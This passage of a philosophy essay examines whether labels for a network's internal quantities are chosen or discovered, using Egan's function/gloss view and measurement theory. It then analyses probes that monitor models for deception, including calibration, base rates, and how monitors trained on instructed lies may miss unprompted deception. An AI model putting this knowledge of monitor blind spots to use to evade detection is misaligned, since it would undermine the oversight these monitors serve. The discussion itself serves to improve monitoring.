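If several labels fit the experimental results, perhaps the interpreter partly chooses what to call the quantity. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a view of this kind. On her account, a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a system computes. The claim that the system's states represent edges, distances or characters is a *gloss*. It helps us understand how computing that function lets the system succeed in its normal surroundings, but it isn't part of the theory.

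One of her examples comes from David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage applies a mathematical filter to the pattern of light on the retina. If the same mechanism were part of an ear, it would compute the same function, but we would say it represented something about sound.

In Haiku, the function is roughly to add some numbers and compare the total with another. We can describe this function in terms of "characters" or "columns", whichever better explains the text in front of us. This seems sensible for ordinary English prose, where the two coincide.

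But the line between function and gloss is less clear than it looks. Suppose a later layer adds the coordinates 1 and 2 and gets 3. We could say that the network has added 1 and 2, or that it has multiplied 10 by 100 and got 1,000, just as a slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths. Which function the network computes depends on which numbers we take its states to stand for, so Egan's theory needs an interpretation even before the gloss.

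Egan could reply that the text settles this, because a network that takes in "10" and "100" and outputs "1000" is multiplying. That is reasonable, but it relies on what the numerals mean to the people who use them. For a calculation in the middle of a network, with no numerals nearby, it is harder to say which operation the network is performing.

In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) present a theory that assigns a property to each position in a vector and describes how a transformer's operations preserve or combine these properties. They state that such an assignment doesn't explain why a state has one content rather than another.

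Researchers choose what to study, but their choice doesn't determine what is true of it. Williams and colleagues argue that a neural network has no single correct division into parts, and that the best division depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand how a model generalises or detect deception. A biologist can likewise study a cell or a whole organ, depending on the question. Both levels can be real, and choosing between them doesn't make the findings merely the biologist's interpretation.

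### Beliefs and kilograms

Paul Churchland, and later Robert Matthews, compared attributing beliefs to people with assigning numbers to objects. When we say a stone has a mass of 5 kilograms, we use the number 5 to pick out one of the masses a stone could have. We don't expect to find the number inside the stone. Similarly, when we say Anna believes it is raining, we use a proposition to pick out one of the many states she could be in. Nothing in her head has to resemble that proposition or the sentence we use to express it.

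On this view, to say that Haiku's state represents 42 characters is to locate it among the other states Haiku could have been in, not to imply that some part of the network contains a 42. This fits the evidence well, since researchers found a point on a curve.

People choose the unit of mass, but they don't choose how much mass an object has, so the analogy with measurement doesn't show that beliefs are less real than they seem, as people sometimes think. For mass, the uniqueness theorem specifies exactly how much of the scale is a matter of choice. Nobody seems to have proved a comparable theorem for beliefs, so we can't tell which differences between two attributions matter and which are like the difference between pounds and kilograms.

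Haiku's count is a more favourable case, because we know some ways to change the numbers, such as doubling every length, that leave the line-breaking rule intact. Replacing characters with columns is a different kind of change, closer to replacing mass with volume than kilograms with pounds. We have to know that we are measuring mass before we can say that a stone has a mass of 5 kilograms. So the analogy helps with the unit and the value, but only after we have identified the kind of quantity.

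### Predictions about new cases

Realists about measurement think there is something for our numbers to get right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that otherwise we couldn't make sense of measurement error, or of why newer instruments tend to be more accurate than older ones. Realism also explains why different methods often agree.

A realist about a network's contents can make a similar argument from experiments. If "character count" were only a convenient name, it would be surprising that researchers can use it to predict what happens on new text or when they swap one count for another. Williams and colleagues also hold that internal structure explains something only once its effects on behaviour confirm its role. Those effects don't depend on anyone's preferred description.

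The invented coordinate is a good test of this reply because a third label, the number of digits, also fits it perfectly. The numbers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 have 1, 2, 3 and 4 digits, always one more than the coordinate. We can separate this label from the logarithm by giving the network the number 500. The coordinate will be 2 if it follows the number of digits and about 2.7 if it follows the logarithm. Either result rules out one of the two labels, regardless of which one the interpreter prefers.

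Testing the network on 500 can't show whether the coordinate represents the number or its logarithm, because we would expect a coordinate of 2.7 either way. An intervention can't show this either. Suppose we set the coordinate to 2 while the text contains "10", and the network continues as if the text contained "100". We can describe the new state as representing either 100 or a logarithm of 2.

If we ask a network for the number halfway between 10 and 1,000, the right answer is 505. Averaging the coordinates 1 and 3 gives 2, which stands for 100, so a network that answers 505 must do more than average the coordinates. We learn something about its operations from this, but we can still describe them either as calculations with compressed numbers or as calculations that first undo a logarithm. There seems to be nothing left for an experiment to find, and the choice between the two descriptions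 is only a matter of convenience.

The realist reply therefore works for labels that some input or intervention could distinguish, such as digits and logarithms, but not when one label is just a rewriting of the other. Egan can accept this, since even a gloss has to fit what the system responds to. The experiments also test only the labels that someone has thought of, as do Harding's criteria of information, use and error.

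### What a score of 0.9 means

Labels have practical consequences when developers use probes to monitor models. A probe might check each answer for signs of deception, for example. Such a probe usually computes a weighted sum *z* of the activations, including a constant, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A score of 0.9, which corresponds to a *z* of about 2.2, is only an indication in Tal's terms. The claim "This answer is deceptive with a probability of 90%" is an outcome, and it needs a calibration to support it.

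If we double all the weights and the constant, the monitor still ranks every answer in the same order, but a score of 0.9 becomes 0.988. How large the weights grow depends partly on details of training, such as the strength of weight decay. Without calibration, the score is therefore at best ordinal, so we can use it to tell which of two answers looks more suspicious but not how suspicious either is.

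The usual way to calibrate a monitor is to collect many answers with scores near 0.9 and check whether about 90% of them are in fact deceptive. Even a monitor that passes this test can mislead in a different setting. Suppose that half of the answers in the calibration data were deceptive. A score of 0.9 then means that the activations favour deception by 9 to 1. If only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive once the model is in use, the odds for an answer with this score are

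$$9 \times \frac{1}{999} \approx 0.009.$$

Of the answers that score 0.9, 90% would be deceptive in one setting and about 0.9% in the other, provided that honest and deceptive answers otherwise look the same as they did in the calibration data. A higher score also need not mean a bigger lie, just as a higher chance of rain need not mean heavier rain.

Calibration also requires someone to decide which answers are deceptive. Researchers can easily get examples by telling a model to lie, but the resulting monitor may be well calibrated for detecting when a model is following such instructions and useless for detecting a model that deceives people without being told to. The Encyclopedia likewise notes that a good statistical fit doesn't settle what a psychological questionnaire measures. It cites Denny Borsboom's proposal that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it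 cause differences in the results.

We have to ask which attribute a probe is meant to measure. Probes for the character count are trained on the true counts in the text, but we may want to know the count Haiku represents. The string "@@" helps distinguish the two because it disrupts Haiku's line breaks without changing the length of the line. If a probe still gave the true count there, it would measure the text well but would be poor at detecting Haiku's mistake.

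Regnault's test is also useful for monitors. Developers can train several monitors on different examples of deception and compare their scores on the same answers. If one gives an answer 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, at least one is wrong, and developers can tell this without knowing whether the answer is deceptive. If all the monitors give 0.9, they might still share an error, as Wedgwood's critics might have done, especially if every training example came from a model told to lie.

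A model's activations can change whenever developers train it further, while a thermometer's glass and mercury stay much the same. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists such changes, along with the dependence of results on context, among the reasons AI is hard to measure. After an update, the old monitor will still produce scores between 0 and 1, but developers have to collect and label new answers and recalibrate it to know what a 0.9 means for the new model.
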